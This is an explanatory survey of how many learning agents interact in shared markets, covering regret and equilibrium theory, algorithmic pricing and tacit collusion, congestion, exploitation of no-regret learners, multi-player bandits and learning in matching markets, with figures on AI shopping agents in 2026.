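# Many autonomous AI agents learning at once in shared markets

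## Learning agents, shared markets and how outcomes are measured

A learning agent is software that makes repeated choices on behalf of a person or firm, its principal, and adjusts them based on the results. Companies use such software to set prices and buy supplies, and increasingly to hire and schedule work. When agents of different principals operate in one market, each learns from results that depend partly on the others' choices. Economists and computer scientists study the consequences in fields such as learning in games and algorithmic pricing. Roughly, they ask whether the market as a whole ends up serving the people in it.

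### Fifty buyers and twenty carriers

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a truck freight market in which fifty purchasing agents choose among twenty carriers every day for thirty days. Each agent acts for one shipper, its principal, and has one load to move. The agent ranks three carriers, and the platform offers the load to each in turn until one has space. If all three are full, the load stays behind and the shipper bears a delay cost. Carriers that turn loads away raise their prices for the next day. Carriers receive a review for each shipment they complete, so a carrier that nobody picks receives none.

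The twenty carriers together have room for 1.3 times the expected demand, but each can take at most 70 tons a day, while the fifty loads total about 800 tons on average. Coordinating the buyers is therefore a problem in itself. With language-model agents (agents whose choices come from a prompted or further trained large language model), up to 76% of first-day requests went to one carrier.

Suppose an agent has had good service from carrier 4 but sends one load to carrier 11, which has no reviews, to find out how it performs. This is called exploration, which means trying an option to learn its value even though a better-known one might have served better. Apart from posted prices and ratings, the agent learns only how carrier 11 handled the load, not how carrier 4 or any of the other eighteen would have. Choosing repeatedly with such limited feedback is called a bandit problem, after the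 slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine she plays.

If only one shipper were learning, its agent could treat the carriers as fixed. A carrier that delivers on time eight days in ten would continue to do so, the agent's average over past trials would approach 0.8, and the agent could explore less and less as its records grew. With fifty learners, the agents' own choices change the conditions they are learning about. Under the simulation's price rule, a carrier that receives requests for twice its capacity charges 10% more the next day. One agent's trial uses capacity, may move another shipper's load down the list, and slightly affects the next day's price. The other agents record these changes and adjust their choices, so the first agent finds a different market when it returns. Its average over past trials may describe conditions that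 no longer hold, and if it has stopped exploring, it will miss the change.

### Regret

The usual yardstick for how well an agent has learned is regret: how much more the best single fixed choice would have earned, with everyone else's past play held fixed. Over T rounds,

R_T = max_a Σ_t u(a, b_t) − Σ_t u(a_t, b_t)

where a_t is the agent's choice in round t, b_t is everything the other agents did in that round, and u is the payoff. The first sum uses one option, a, in every round. The second adds up what the agent really received.

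For example, a shipper's agent might choose between carrier A, which is excellent when it has room and poor when too many others use it, and carrier B, which is always average.

| Round | What the others did | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Agent's choice | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left A free | 8 | 5 | B | 5 |
| 2 | crowded A | 2 | 5 | A | 2 |
| 3 | left A free | 8 | 5 | B | 5 |
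| 4 | left A free | 8 | 5 | A | 8 |
| 5 | crowded A | 2 | 5 | B | 5 |
| Total | | 28 | 25 | | 25 |

The best fixed choice was A, worth 28, so the regret is 28 − 25 = 3, or 0.6 a round. A learning rule has vanishing regret if this average per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. (A stricter measure, swap regret, asks what the agent would have gained by replacing every past use of one option by another, choice by choice.)

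The agent in the table could not have computed its own regret, because it saw A's payoff in only two of the five rounds. Those payoffs, 2 and 8, average 5, which is no better than B, but A's average over all five rounds was 5.6. Regret also doesn't measure what a different policy would have earned, because it holds the other agents' choices fixed. If the agent had booked A in all five rounds, the others would have found a fuller carrier and might have gone elsewhere.

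### Equilibrium, price and waste

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose two shippers each choose between two carriers, and each carrier has room for one load. A load is worth 10 to its shipper if the shippers choose different carriers, and 4 on average if they choose the same one. Choosing different carriers is then an equilibrium, because a shipper that switched would get 4 on average instead of 10.

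Suppose two sellers compete on price, offering identical goods that cost them 1 dollar each to 100 buyers who will pay up to 2 dollars and always take the cheaper offer. If both charge 1.50, they split the market and earn 25 dollars each. A seller that cuts its price to 1.49 wins every buyer and earns 49. Undercutting remains profitable until the price is within a cent or two of cost, which is the equilibrium. When the goods are differentiated, like two brands of coffee, a price cut wins over only some of the rival's customers. Suppose each brand costs 1 dollar per unit and sells 13 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) units. The equilibrium price is then 5 dollars, well above cost. In both cases, the competitive price means the equilibrium price when sellers compete for a single round, and any higher price is supracompetitive.

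A price index puts different markets on one scale, with 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, which is what the sellers would charge if they maximised their joint profit. In the coffee example, the competitive price is 5 and the monopoly price is 7, so a price of 6 has an index of (6 − 5)/(7 − 5) = 0.5. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) instead sets 0 at the cost of one more unit and 1 at the highest price the sellers may charge.

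In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects to be punished for cutting its price. At a price of 7, each coffee seller earns 36 a day. A seller that cuts its price to 5.50 earns 40.5 for one day, a gain of 4.5. If its rival then drops to 5 and the seller has to follow, both earn only 32 a day, which is 4 less than they earned at 7. The seller that made the cut still comes out 0.5 ahead if the punishment lasts one day, but it loses 3.5 overall if the punishment lasts two.

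The standard ratio for measuring other kinds of waste is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. Suppose fifty trucks each choose between a depot where unloading always takes 50 minutes and another where it takes one minute per truck present. All fifty choosing the second depot is an equilibrium, since each waits 50 minutes and would wait just as long at the first. The total wait is 2,500 minutes. An even split would give the lowest possible total, 1,875 minutes, so the ratio is 1.33.

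### Four ways a market of learners can go wrong

The depot is an example of congestion, a loss that arises because too many agents choose the same limited option. Every truck there has zero regret, so none has learned badly, but a quarter of the waiting time is still avoidable.

An investigator who measures only averages will miss instability. If two carriers each have room for 25 loads, and fifty agents with one load each all avoid whichever carrier was full the day before, then all fifty may go to the first carrier on Monday and the second on Tuesday, leaving half the loads behind each day. Over a fortnight, each carrier still receives exactly half of the requests, which looks like a perfect division of the work. Studies of learning agents therefore need to report how outcomes change over time as well as their mean.

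Learning agents can also fail by settling on a poor option or by taking so long to find a good one that it no longer matters. Feedback makes a large difference. A seller that knows how demand works and can see its rival's price can calculate what every other price would have earned, so it no longer faces a bandit problem. Bichler and colleagues let pairs of standard learning algorithms compete in a market with identical goods. Two algorithms that both used the rival's price settled near the competitive price within 10,000 periods, while pairs in which neither did took a median of 600,000. For sellers that reprice every hour, that is about 68 years, during which customers face prices set by algorithms that are still learning.

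Finally, prices can end up supracompetitive, meaning above the competitive level. Tacit collusion is only one possible cause. In the same tournament, two copies of UCB, a bandit algorithm that favours whichever option could still plausibly turn out best, finished with an index of 0.93. Each copy learned only from its own profits and had no model of how a rival would respond to a price cut, so it is hard to attribute that result to a threat of punishment. Supracompetitive prices are a failure for the buyers, who pay them, but not for the sellers' principals.

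One market can show several of these at once. When Bichler and colleagues paired two differently configured language-model agents, one posted a high price and the other learned to sell just below it. The first occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Prices never settled, and they stayed above cost.

### Which agents are in use

Purchasing agents that act for consumers reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026, but their share of trade is still small. They complete about 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% by value, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the technology outlet The Next Web. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026); over the same days a year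 earlier, it processed $40 billion in payments of every kind. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

The much larger figures in circulation often measure something else. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% over the year, but that traffic consists of people who click on a link. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) makes a useful distinction between an assistant that recommends products and an agent that selects one, subject to the buyer's approval.

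Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders that agents placed on the company's network. Forter screens online orders for fraud and has a commercial interest in the subject. Agent orders ran at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, evidently from a very low base. In the last week of November, Meta's assistant Muse, which launched in September, placed 53% of them, xAI's Grok 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT 18%. This concentration matters for congestion because when many principals rely on the same or similar models, their choices and errors coincide, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

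Many shops block AI shopping agents. In a test of 200 websites that 凤凰网 describes, about half of the large retailers and popular brands refused to let an AI assistant complete a purchase, and eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's all restrict agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant outright, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, points to a commercial motive, which is that such retailers want to keep the human attention they can sell to advertisers. Shopify welcomed Muse, and Walmart admits it through its own gateway (PYMNTS, 2026, *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday*). Blocking is effective because most agents use a store's normal pages, as ordinary visitors do, and there they resemble the bots that shops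 already try to stop. Forter found that 80% of agent orders went through these pages. Blocking also limits learning, since an agent gathers little or no information about the offers of a shop that blocks it.

American law has not settled whether online stores may block customers' AI shopping agents. In August 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet browser shops through the customer's own account. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, explain that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed under computer-fraud statutes because the customer accesses the site, using the agent as a tool. Claims under contract and tort law remain open.

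Business buyers and sellers are at an earlier stage in using language-model agents, though not in using algorithms generally. Ezaki and colleagues note that freight platforms have used algorithms to price loads and recommend carriers for a decade, while the first commercial agents that find carriers by themselves appeared in 2026. For merchants, Bichler and colleagues point to vendors' blueprints for agents that connect to a shop's stock and pricing systems and prepare price changes for a person to approve. None of these figures shows how many of the agents are learning agents, which would exclude any that keep no record of how their purchases went.

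### What each kind of evidence can show

Because the agents are so new, most of what researchers know about markets full of them comes from outside those markets. Mathematical theory gives results that hold for every market satisfying its assumptions, but it often cannot identify a single outcome. According to Bichler and colleagues, the classical theory of repeated games shows that patient sellers can sustain prices near the competitive level or near the monopoly level, but it does not predict which a given learning process will reach.

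Researchers can answer that narrower question with simulations. They fix the demand, the costs and the algorithms, run the market for millions of periods, then change one of these and run it again. The results may not hold under other conditions. The UCB result, for example, did not extend to most of the other algorithms in the same market, which ended near the competitive price.

Experiments with language-model agents use commercial models that get their aims from a prompt rather than a formula, so nobody can derive their behaviour in advance. The researcher still controls the market and knows the truth about the goods. In *Toolflation* (2026), for instance, seller agents rewrite the descriptions of software tools, buyer agents choose from the descriptions alone, and the experimenters score each choice against the tool's recorded output. Such results can depend on small details of the set-up,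 such as whether a pricing agent reads a raw list of past prices or a summary of its own profits, and vendors replace the models every few months.

Observing systems in use provides evidence that no laboratory market can match, because real money and real customers are involved. But comparisons are difficult, since an outside observer seldom knows which sellers run which software and cannot rerun the same season without it. Stripe's count shows how much agents bought over one weekend in November, but not whether anyone paid more because of them.

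## Theory: what low regret guarantees when every agent learns

Regret measures one agent's performance, but prices and queues depend on what all the agents do. An old result in game theory shows that if every agent's average regret shrinks towards zero, their average joint play approaches a set of outcomes called coarse correlated equilibria. That set includes outcomes with competitive prices and outcomes with high prices, so much of the theory concerns the extra conditions that rule out high prices.

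### Equilibrium on average

Low regret is fairly easy to achieve. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the standard methods. One of them, exponential weights, picks each option with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's total payoff so far. After n rounds with k options, its average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n), where h is the largest possible payoff. A seller that chooses among 21 prices and can work out what each would have earned therefore gets its average regret below 5% of h within about 4,900 rounds, or seven months of hourly repricing. If the seller sees only its own profit, the corresponding guarantee takes about 177,000 rounds, or twenty years. The choice must be random, because for any predictable rule, some sequence of payoffs makes its pick the bad option every time.

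To describe where such agents end up, game theorists imagine a mediator who draws a combination of choices, one for each agent, from a known joint distribution and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent would do better on average by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and always use one fixed option. It is a correlated equilibrium if no agent would do better by departing from the advice even after hearing it. Write a for the whole draw, a_i for agent i's part and a_−i for everyone else's. Then the two conditions are

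coarse correlated: E[u_i(a)] ≥ E[u_i(x, a_−i)] for every agent i and fixed option x

correlated: E[u_i(a)] ≥ E[u_i(φ(a_i), a_−i)] for every agent i and every rule φ that replaces options by options

Every Nash equilibrium meets both conditions, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one.

Real markets have no mediator, but a record of past play can stand in for one. Suppose each agent is recommended what it did in a past round, with the same round picked at random for everyone. The first condition then holds exactly when no agent has regret, and the second exactly when no agent has swap regret. So if every agent's regret vanishes, average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and if every agent's swap regret vanishes, it approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. Agents can make swap regret vanish with a construction by Blum and Mansour, which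 runs one copy of an ordinary low-regret method for each option and assigns each copy the rounds in which the agent uses that option.

These guarantees concern averages, and the play itself need not settle. In Hartline's example, two players repeat a version of rock-paper-scissors that penalises ties, and each gives the best reply to the other's last move. They cycle through the same six combinations forever, and the frequencies settle at one sixth each, which is a correlated equilibrium. The averages need not approach one particular equilibrium either, since low regret only requires them to approach the set of equilibria.

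### Two sellers with high prices and no regret

Suppose two sellers have zero cost and post whole-number prices from 1 to 8. A single buyer takes the lower price, and the sellers split the sale if they tie. Both sellers posted the same price in every round: 2 in half of the rounds, 4 in a quarter and 8 in a quarter. For either seller, the best fixed price would have been 7.

| Price both posted | Share of rounds | Each seller earned | A seller would have earned with 7 |
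|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.75 |

Neither seller has any regret, because a high fixed price would lose every sale in the low-price rounds and a low one would give up too much in the high-price rounds. Yet the only equilibrium prices in a single round are 1 and 2. At 3, each seller earns 1.5 and could earn 2 by undercutting, while at 2, cutting to 1 brings no gain.

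Swap regret reveals the pattern because it considers what a seller would gain by changing its price only in the expensive rounds. Replacing 8 with 7 earns 7 instead of 4 in a quarter of the rounds, an average gain of 0.75 a round. Replacing 4 with 3 adds another 0.25. Two sellers with low swap regret could not keep this pattern up, and if they both moved from 8 to 7, either could then gain by replacing 7 with 6.

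In *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that this holds for any such market of two sellers with equal costs, as long as demand does not rise with price. In every correlated equilibrium, each seller earns at most the profit from serving the whole market at one price step above cost. In the example, that maximum is 1 a round, half of what the sellers earned.

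Coarse correlated equilibria, by contrast, can be very profitable. For every such demand curve, Maiti and colleagues construct one that gives each of two sellers at least 1/(4e²), or about 3.4%, of what a monopolist would earn. The most profitable ones they computed for standard demand curves give each seller about 1/e, or 37%. The possible profit falls exponentially with the number of sellers and is negligible beyond five. If only one of two sellers meets the stricter standard of low swap regret, prices may stay high, but in a market of three or more, two sellers that meet it are always enough to bring prices down.

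These results show which records are possible but do not predict what a particular program will do. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study mean-based learners, such as exponential weights, which nearly always choose whatever has the best average payoff so far. When two such low-regret learners compete in a market where the cheaper seller gets every sale, their prices converge to the competitive level. Simulations by Bichler and colleagues gave similar results for most standard learners. Low regret therefore allows high prices in theory, but the most common low-regret methods do not seem to reach them by themselves, at least in this simple market.

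When sellers have different costs, even low swap regret does not determine the price. The higher-cost seller earns nothing in any correlated equilibrium, but the lower-cost seller need not price just below its rival's cost. In simulations by Maiti and colleagues with costs of 0 and 1, the most frequent price was about 0.8, and changing either seller's learning rate changed that price.

### How much waste low regret allows

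Low regret gives a better guarantee for congestion. In the example of the fifty trucks and two depots, a truck without regret waits at most 50 minutes on average, because it could have waited exactly 50 minutes each day by always using the depot with the fixed wait. The average total wait is therefore at most a third above the minimum, no higher than at the worst equilibrium, even if the trucks' daily choices are erratic.

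Avrim Blum, MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth introduced a general measure of this kind, the price of total anarchy. It is the highest average total cost that agents with vanishing regret can produce, divided by the lowest achievable total cost. Tim Roughgarden identified a condition, smoothness, that bounds it in many games at once. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) extends his method to agents that care about each other's costs. In the ordinary case, let C_i(s) be agent i's cost when the agents' joint choice is s, and C(s) the total. The game is smooth if there are numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that for any two joint choices s and s*

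Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s)

The left side adds up the cost each agent would incur if it alone switched to its part of s*. Let s* be the plan with the lowest total cost. An agent without regret has an average cost no higher than if it had always played its part of that plan. Summing over the agents, the average total cost is at most λ C(s*) plus μ times itself, so it is at most λ/(1−μ) times the minimum. For example, if every server's delay is proportional to its load, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 satisfy the condition and the bound is 2.5. The bound holds even if the agents don't know the best plan.

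The bound also applies when learning is imperfect. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) uses a theorem of Roughgarden's in which the error term shrinks at the same rate as the agents' average regret. *Algorithms as Mechanisms* (2015) analyses auctions where it is enough that bidders do not regret failing to bid half of their value. Without some such condition, the bound can fail. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) describes a two-road game in which the price of total anarchy is 1, the best possible, but the average cost under one learning process rises above the minimum as traffic grows.

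These results also assume that each round starts afresh, which is untrue when unserved loads return in later rounds. Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, model routers that learn which servers to send packets to, while rejected packets go back into the queue. They prove that the backlog stays bounded if the servers' total capacity is more than three times the arrival rate and each router receives packets in fewer than half of the time steps. They also show that low regret alone cannot guarantee a bounded backlog when capacity is less than twice the arrival rate.

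Another limitation is that the price of total anarchy measures waste but not how the gains are divided between buyers and sellers. In the two-seller example, the buyer buys whether the price is 2 or 8. The higher price transfers 6 from the buyer to the sellers but wastes nothing, so the market is perfectly efficient by this measure even at 8.

### How rivals would have reacted

The gain from replacing 8 with 7 is calculated as if the rival's price would stay at 8, but a rival that is also learning would respond to the cut. If both sellers eliminate their swap regret, each earns at most 1 a round, which is no more than half of the 2 it earned before.

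Bichler and colleagues caution that the regret they measure depends on the path the rivals actually took. It is not policy regret, which compares whole policies and lets rivals respond to each. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) examines the trade-off between regret and reward more generally. An agent's choices affect what its rival learns, and therefore the agent's own later payoffs, so requiring it to meet the stricter standard of low swap regret can lower its reward. A principal who wants profit may reasonably prefer an agent with higher swap regret.

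### Exploiting a learner

A competitor who knows that an agent learns can take this into account when choosing its own strategy. The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the other side gives its best reply. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild conditions, a strategist can get essentially this value from any low-regret learner by playing the committed strategy every round and waiting for the learner to adapt. The Stackelberg value is at least as high as what the strategist would earn at a Nash equilibrium, and often higher.

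The strategist can sometimes get more against mean-based learners. In their example game below, 0.01 stands in for a small positive number, and each cell lists the strategist's payoff before the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, but the strategist can earn more by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, and its running payoff totals for Left, Middle and Right reach 5, −500 and 0. After the switch, Left loses its lead within five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle now yields 1 a round, but its total catches up only at the end. The strategist therefore collects 2 a round for about 495 rounds, an average of nearly 1 a round over the whole game.

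The learner finishes with a total of 0, and no fixed option would have done better, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is large because Middle would have earned 495 in the rounds when it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner with low swap regret, no strategist can beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows the converse, that for any learner without this property, a strategist can beat that value by more in some game. When the players have private information, as in most auctions, even low swap regret is not always enough. Hartline cites a result by Braverman and colleagues in which a seller extracts the entire surplus of a buyer whose agent is mean-based.

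Low swap regret protects the learner in this sense, but it does not protect the buyers in a market. Suppose one of the two sellers with prices from 1 to 8 stops learning and tosses a coin each day between 4 and 8. The other's best reply is to post 7, which sells on half of the days and earns 3.5 a day on average. Posting 3 would sell every day but earn only 3. The coin-tosser sells at 4 on the other days and averages 2 a day. Both sellers earn more than the 1 that any correlated equilibrium allows, and the buyer pays 5.5 on average. The learner has no regret of either kind. The coin-tosser has high regret, since always posting 6 against a price of 7 would have earned 6 a day. But if it acted on that regret, the learner would soon cut its own price.

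Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this in general. Against any low-regret learner, including one with low swap regret, a second seller can keep prices at a constant fraction of the monopoly level by drawing its own prices from a fixed distribution. They compute that this fraction is at least 0.74. The second seller doesn't have to optimise exactly, because prices are high whenever it earns at least as much as it would from random pricing. The learner also gains, so its principal has little reason to replace it. A fixed distribution cannot react to a price cut, so neither seller is threatening the other. This contradicts the common view among economists that prices stay high only through threats or a seller's failure to optimise.

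Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to the original paper's title. He argues that collusion requires at least two parties who could have behaved otherwise, and here the learner does only what a good pricing algorithm should. He calls the outcome non-competitive and attributes it to the other seller alone. He seems right about who is to blame, though this makes no difference to the buyer. Hartline also acknowledges that a regulator may be unable to tell a manipulative seller from one that sets prices naively, so he concludes that competitive prices require rules against both.

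### Misreporting to one's own agent

A principal can exploit other people's learners by giving its own agent false information, without writing a strategic algorithm. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. In the paper's example, scaled up to whole numbers, the price is 120 minus total output, and each firm's cost is 60 per unit. Low-regret agents in this market converge, on average, to the Nash equilibrium for the costs their principals report.

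| Cost A reports | Cost B reports | Price | A's true profit | B's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
| 45 | 60 | 75 | 450 | 225 |
| 48 | 48 | 72 | 288 | 288 |

If firm A tells its agent that a unit costs 45, the agent produces 30 units instead of 20. This would lower A's profit if B's output stayed the same, but B's agent learns to cut its output from 20 units to 15, so A earns more. An agent told the true cost would never learn to do this, because it minimises regret and so treats B's output as given. But firm B has the same incentive to misreport. Once both misreport as profitably as they can, each reports 48 and earns 28% less than if both had been truthful, while customers pay a lower price.

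The effect on the principals depends on the game. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, both principals misreport and both end up better off. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, truthful bidding is always optimal for a person, but Kolumbus and Nisan find that users of learning agents gain by misreporting their values to their agents. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid below their value, users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

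When firms compete on price, principals have an incentive to overstate their costs, which raises prices. In the example of the two coffee brands, the true cost is 1 dollar a unit, and we assume the agents settle at the equilibrium for the reported costs. If both principals report truthfully, both agents charge the competitive price of 5 dollars and each brand earns 32 a day. If one principal reports a cost of 1.75, its agent charges 5.40 and the other agent raises its price to 5.10. The first brand then earns 32.12 and the other earns 33.62. If both report 1.75, both agents charge 5.50 and each brand earns 33.75, and neither agent has any regret measured against the reported costs.

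## Theory: learning while competing for scarce places

Suppose ten agents each choose one of ten loading slots at random for a truck. An agent has a slot to itself only if the other nine all choose differently, which happens with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. On average, the agents choose about 6.5 different slots, so about 6.5 trucks load if a slot can still serve one of the agents that chose it, but only 3.9 load if a clash spoils the slot for everyone. A dispatcher could have placed all ten trucks. The agents would lose this much even if every slot were equally good and they all knew it. When they also have to find out which slots are good, one agent's trial can spoil another's.

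### When a clash leaves everyone with nothing

In a multi-player bandit problem, several agents choose among the same options, and any that choose the same one in the same round collide and earn nothing. Most of the research concerns radio devices that look for free channels without a central controller, as Boursier and Perchet explain in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (2022). An agent that chooses option k earns

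r = X_k × (1 − c_k)

where X_k is the option's quality in that round, with an unknown average μ_k, and c_k is 1 if another agent chose k as well and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually measure regret for the whole group here: how much more the agents would have earned in total if they had occupied the best options from the start, one each.

An agent that sees only its own reward cannot tell a bad option from a crowded one. Suppose slot A works on 80% of days but a rival also turns up on half of them, at random, while slot B works on 40% of days and attracts no rivals. The agent succeeds on 40% of days at either slot, so the two records look the same. But if it could alternate with its rival, it would succeed on 80% of its days at A, while no arrangement would improve B. *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2017) therefore distinguishes three levels of feedback. An agent may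 see both whether the slot was working and whether there was a collision, see whether the slot was working but notice a collision only when it was, or see only the reward. Cheap networked sensors usually see only the reward.

Agents that can rank the slots reliably can share them by taking turns. If the agents are numbered from 1 to M, agent 1 takes the best slot on its list in the first round, agent 2 takes the second best, and so on. In each later round, every agent moves down one place, except the one in last place, which moves to the top. The agents never collide as long as their lists agree, and each gets the best slot equally often.

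The agents can assign the numbers themselves. In a routine called musical chairs, each agent picks slots at random until it has one to itself and then stays there, so its slot can serve as its number. With ten agents and ten slots, the last agent to settle has one free slot to find, which takes ten tries on average. The agents can also estimate how many of them there are from how often they collide. If M agents all choose among ten slots at random, each collides in a share 1 − 0.9^(M−1) of rounds, which is 34% for five agents and 61% for ten.

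Collisions can also carry messages. Two agents agree that in certain rounds one will send the other a bit, choosing the other's slot for 1 and staying away for 0. To send the estimate 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, the sender collides, stays away and collides again. Both agents lose a round's reward for each 1, but they need few messages compared with the rounds they spend exploring. By pooling their estimates, agents with the same values for the slots can match the long-run regret of a planner who controls them all. Besson and Kaufmann's earlier lower bound, which is M times as high, applies only to agents that ignore the information in collisions.

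Boursier and Perchet nevertheless consider these schemes unrealistic. The agents must keep a common clock, and the burden of communicating grows with the number of agents and slots. If they see only rewards, they must also repeat each signal many times, because a zero may just mean that the slot gave no reward that time.

Agents of unrelated principals would probably have no such protocol. Besson and Kaufmann tried doing without one by having each agent run a standard single-agent bandit algorithm and treat a collision like any other poor result. With nine slots this worked surprisingly well, because agents got poor results from crowded slots and moved to different ones. With two or three agents and three slots that succeeded 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, most runs also went well, but a small share had very large losses.

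Agents can keep colliding indefinitely. For example, if two copies of a deterministic rule have identical records, they choose the same slot, both earn zero, and still have identical records, so they collide again. Boursier and Perchet have proved that, for idealised computers with unlimited precision, the expected loss from independent learning grows in proportion to time. Whether this also holds for real computers is an open question.

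The survey describes a field trial in Rennes in which, after only 129 transmissions, a device that learned which of three radio channels to use had twice the success rate of devices choosing at random. But the trial had only one learner among other traffic, so it could not show whether many learners would hinder each other.

### Agents that want the best slot for themselves

Protocols for sharing slots assume that every agent follows them. In *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, Boursier and Perchet (2020) list several ways an agent can gain by cheating. If agents keep the first good slot they secure, a cheating agent can stop exploring early and grab one. If agents pool their estimates, it can send false ones to steer the others away from the best slot. If agents abandon any slot that a hostile device seems to be jamming, it can pretend to be a jammer and soon have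 the slot to itself.

Taking turns removes the race for the best slot, and agents can detect interference with their messages by having the receiver send each one back. A collision signals a 1, and an outsider can add collisions but not remove them, so it can change a 0 to a 1 but not the reverse. An altered message therefore cannot be restored on its way back, and the sender sees that it differs from the original.

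The agents then need a punishment that leaves a cheat worse off than cooperating. Suppose ten agents take turns at ten slots, one of which yields a reward of 1 per round and the others 0.2, so that each agent averages 0.28. If the nine honest agents punished a cheat by choosing slots uniformly at random, the cheat could stay on the best slot, have it to itself 39% of the time and average 0.39. The honest agents therefore have to choose the better slots more often. If each chooses the best slot 22% of the time and every other slot at least 7%, the cheat averages no more than about 0.11 wherever it goes. The punishment lowers everyone's earnings, because nobody knows who cheated. As in tacit collusion, the threat is meant to deter cheating so that the punishment is never used, though here it protects an efficient way of sharing. With this threat in place, the most an agent can gain by cheating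 over T rounds grows like log T, so the gain per round becomes negligible as T grows.

None of this works if agents see only their own rewards. If one agent always occupies the best slot, the others get zero reward there, just as they would if the slot were worthless and there were one fewer agent. Any algorithm that learns to avoid worthless slots will therefore leave the best slot to the agent occupying it. Boursier and Perchet prove that no algorithm in this setting can both have vanishing average regret in every market and make cheating unprofitable.

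The paper also proves a similar result for agents that value the slots differently, even when the agents observe every collision. If the group aims for the highest total value, an agent can behave as though only its favourite slot had any value. The paper therefore uses a less ambitious benchmark, in which the agents choose in a random order and each takes the best slot left. An agent gains nothing by lying under that rule, but the total value can be lower. The paper's algorithm approaches this benchmark, provided the agents' values do not differ too much.

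### Hirers that learn and workers that choose

In most markets, when several agents compete for a place, one of them gets it. Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019), in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, model this with employers on an online labour platform, each of which has a stream of similar tasks. In every round, each employer makes an offer to one worker, and each worker accepts the offer from the employer it ranks highest. A successful employer observes how well the job went, which gives it a noisy estimate of the worker's average value to it. A rejected employer earns nothing and learns nothing about the worker's quality. There are at least as many workers as employers, and the workers know their own rankings of employers from the start.

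A matching is stable if no hirer and worker both prefer each other to their current partners. When everyone's preferences are known, the Gale–Shapley algorithm finds a stable matching. Each hirer proposes to its favourite worker, each worker provisionally keeps the best proposal, and rejected hirers propose to their next choice until there are no new proposals. Among all stable matchings, the result is the best for every hirer and the worst for every worker.

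Stable regret compares what a hirer earned with what it would have earned from its partner in a stable matching. Over n rounds, hirer i's stable regret is

R_i(n) = n μ_i(m_i) − Σ_t E[X_i(t)]

where m_i is that partner, μ_i(m_i) is the partner's average value to the hirer, and X_i(t) is what the hirer received in round t. If there are several stable matchings, m_i may be the hirer's best or worst stable partner, and the choice matters a good deal. Unlike ordinary regret, this benchmark does not hold the other agents' past play fixed.

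The simplest method is for the platform to send every hirer to every worker a set number of times and then run Gale–Shapley once on the hirers' estimates. Regret against the best stable partner then grows only like log n. But one hirer's result depends on how well the others have learned. Suppose hirer A values workers 1 and 2 at 0.51 and 0.50, hirer B values them at 0.2 and 0.9, and both workers prefer A. If A ranks them in the wrong order, it gets worker 2 and loses 0.01 a round, while B gets worker 1 and loses 0.7. B can easily tell which worker it prefers, but it cannot rely on getting worker 2 until A detects a difference of 0.01, which takes on the order of 10,000 trials if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The platform would also have to know this difference in advance to set the length of the trial period.

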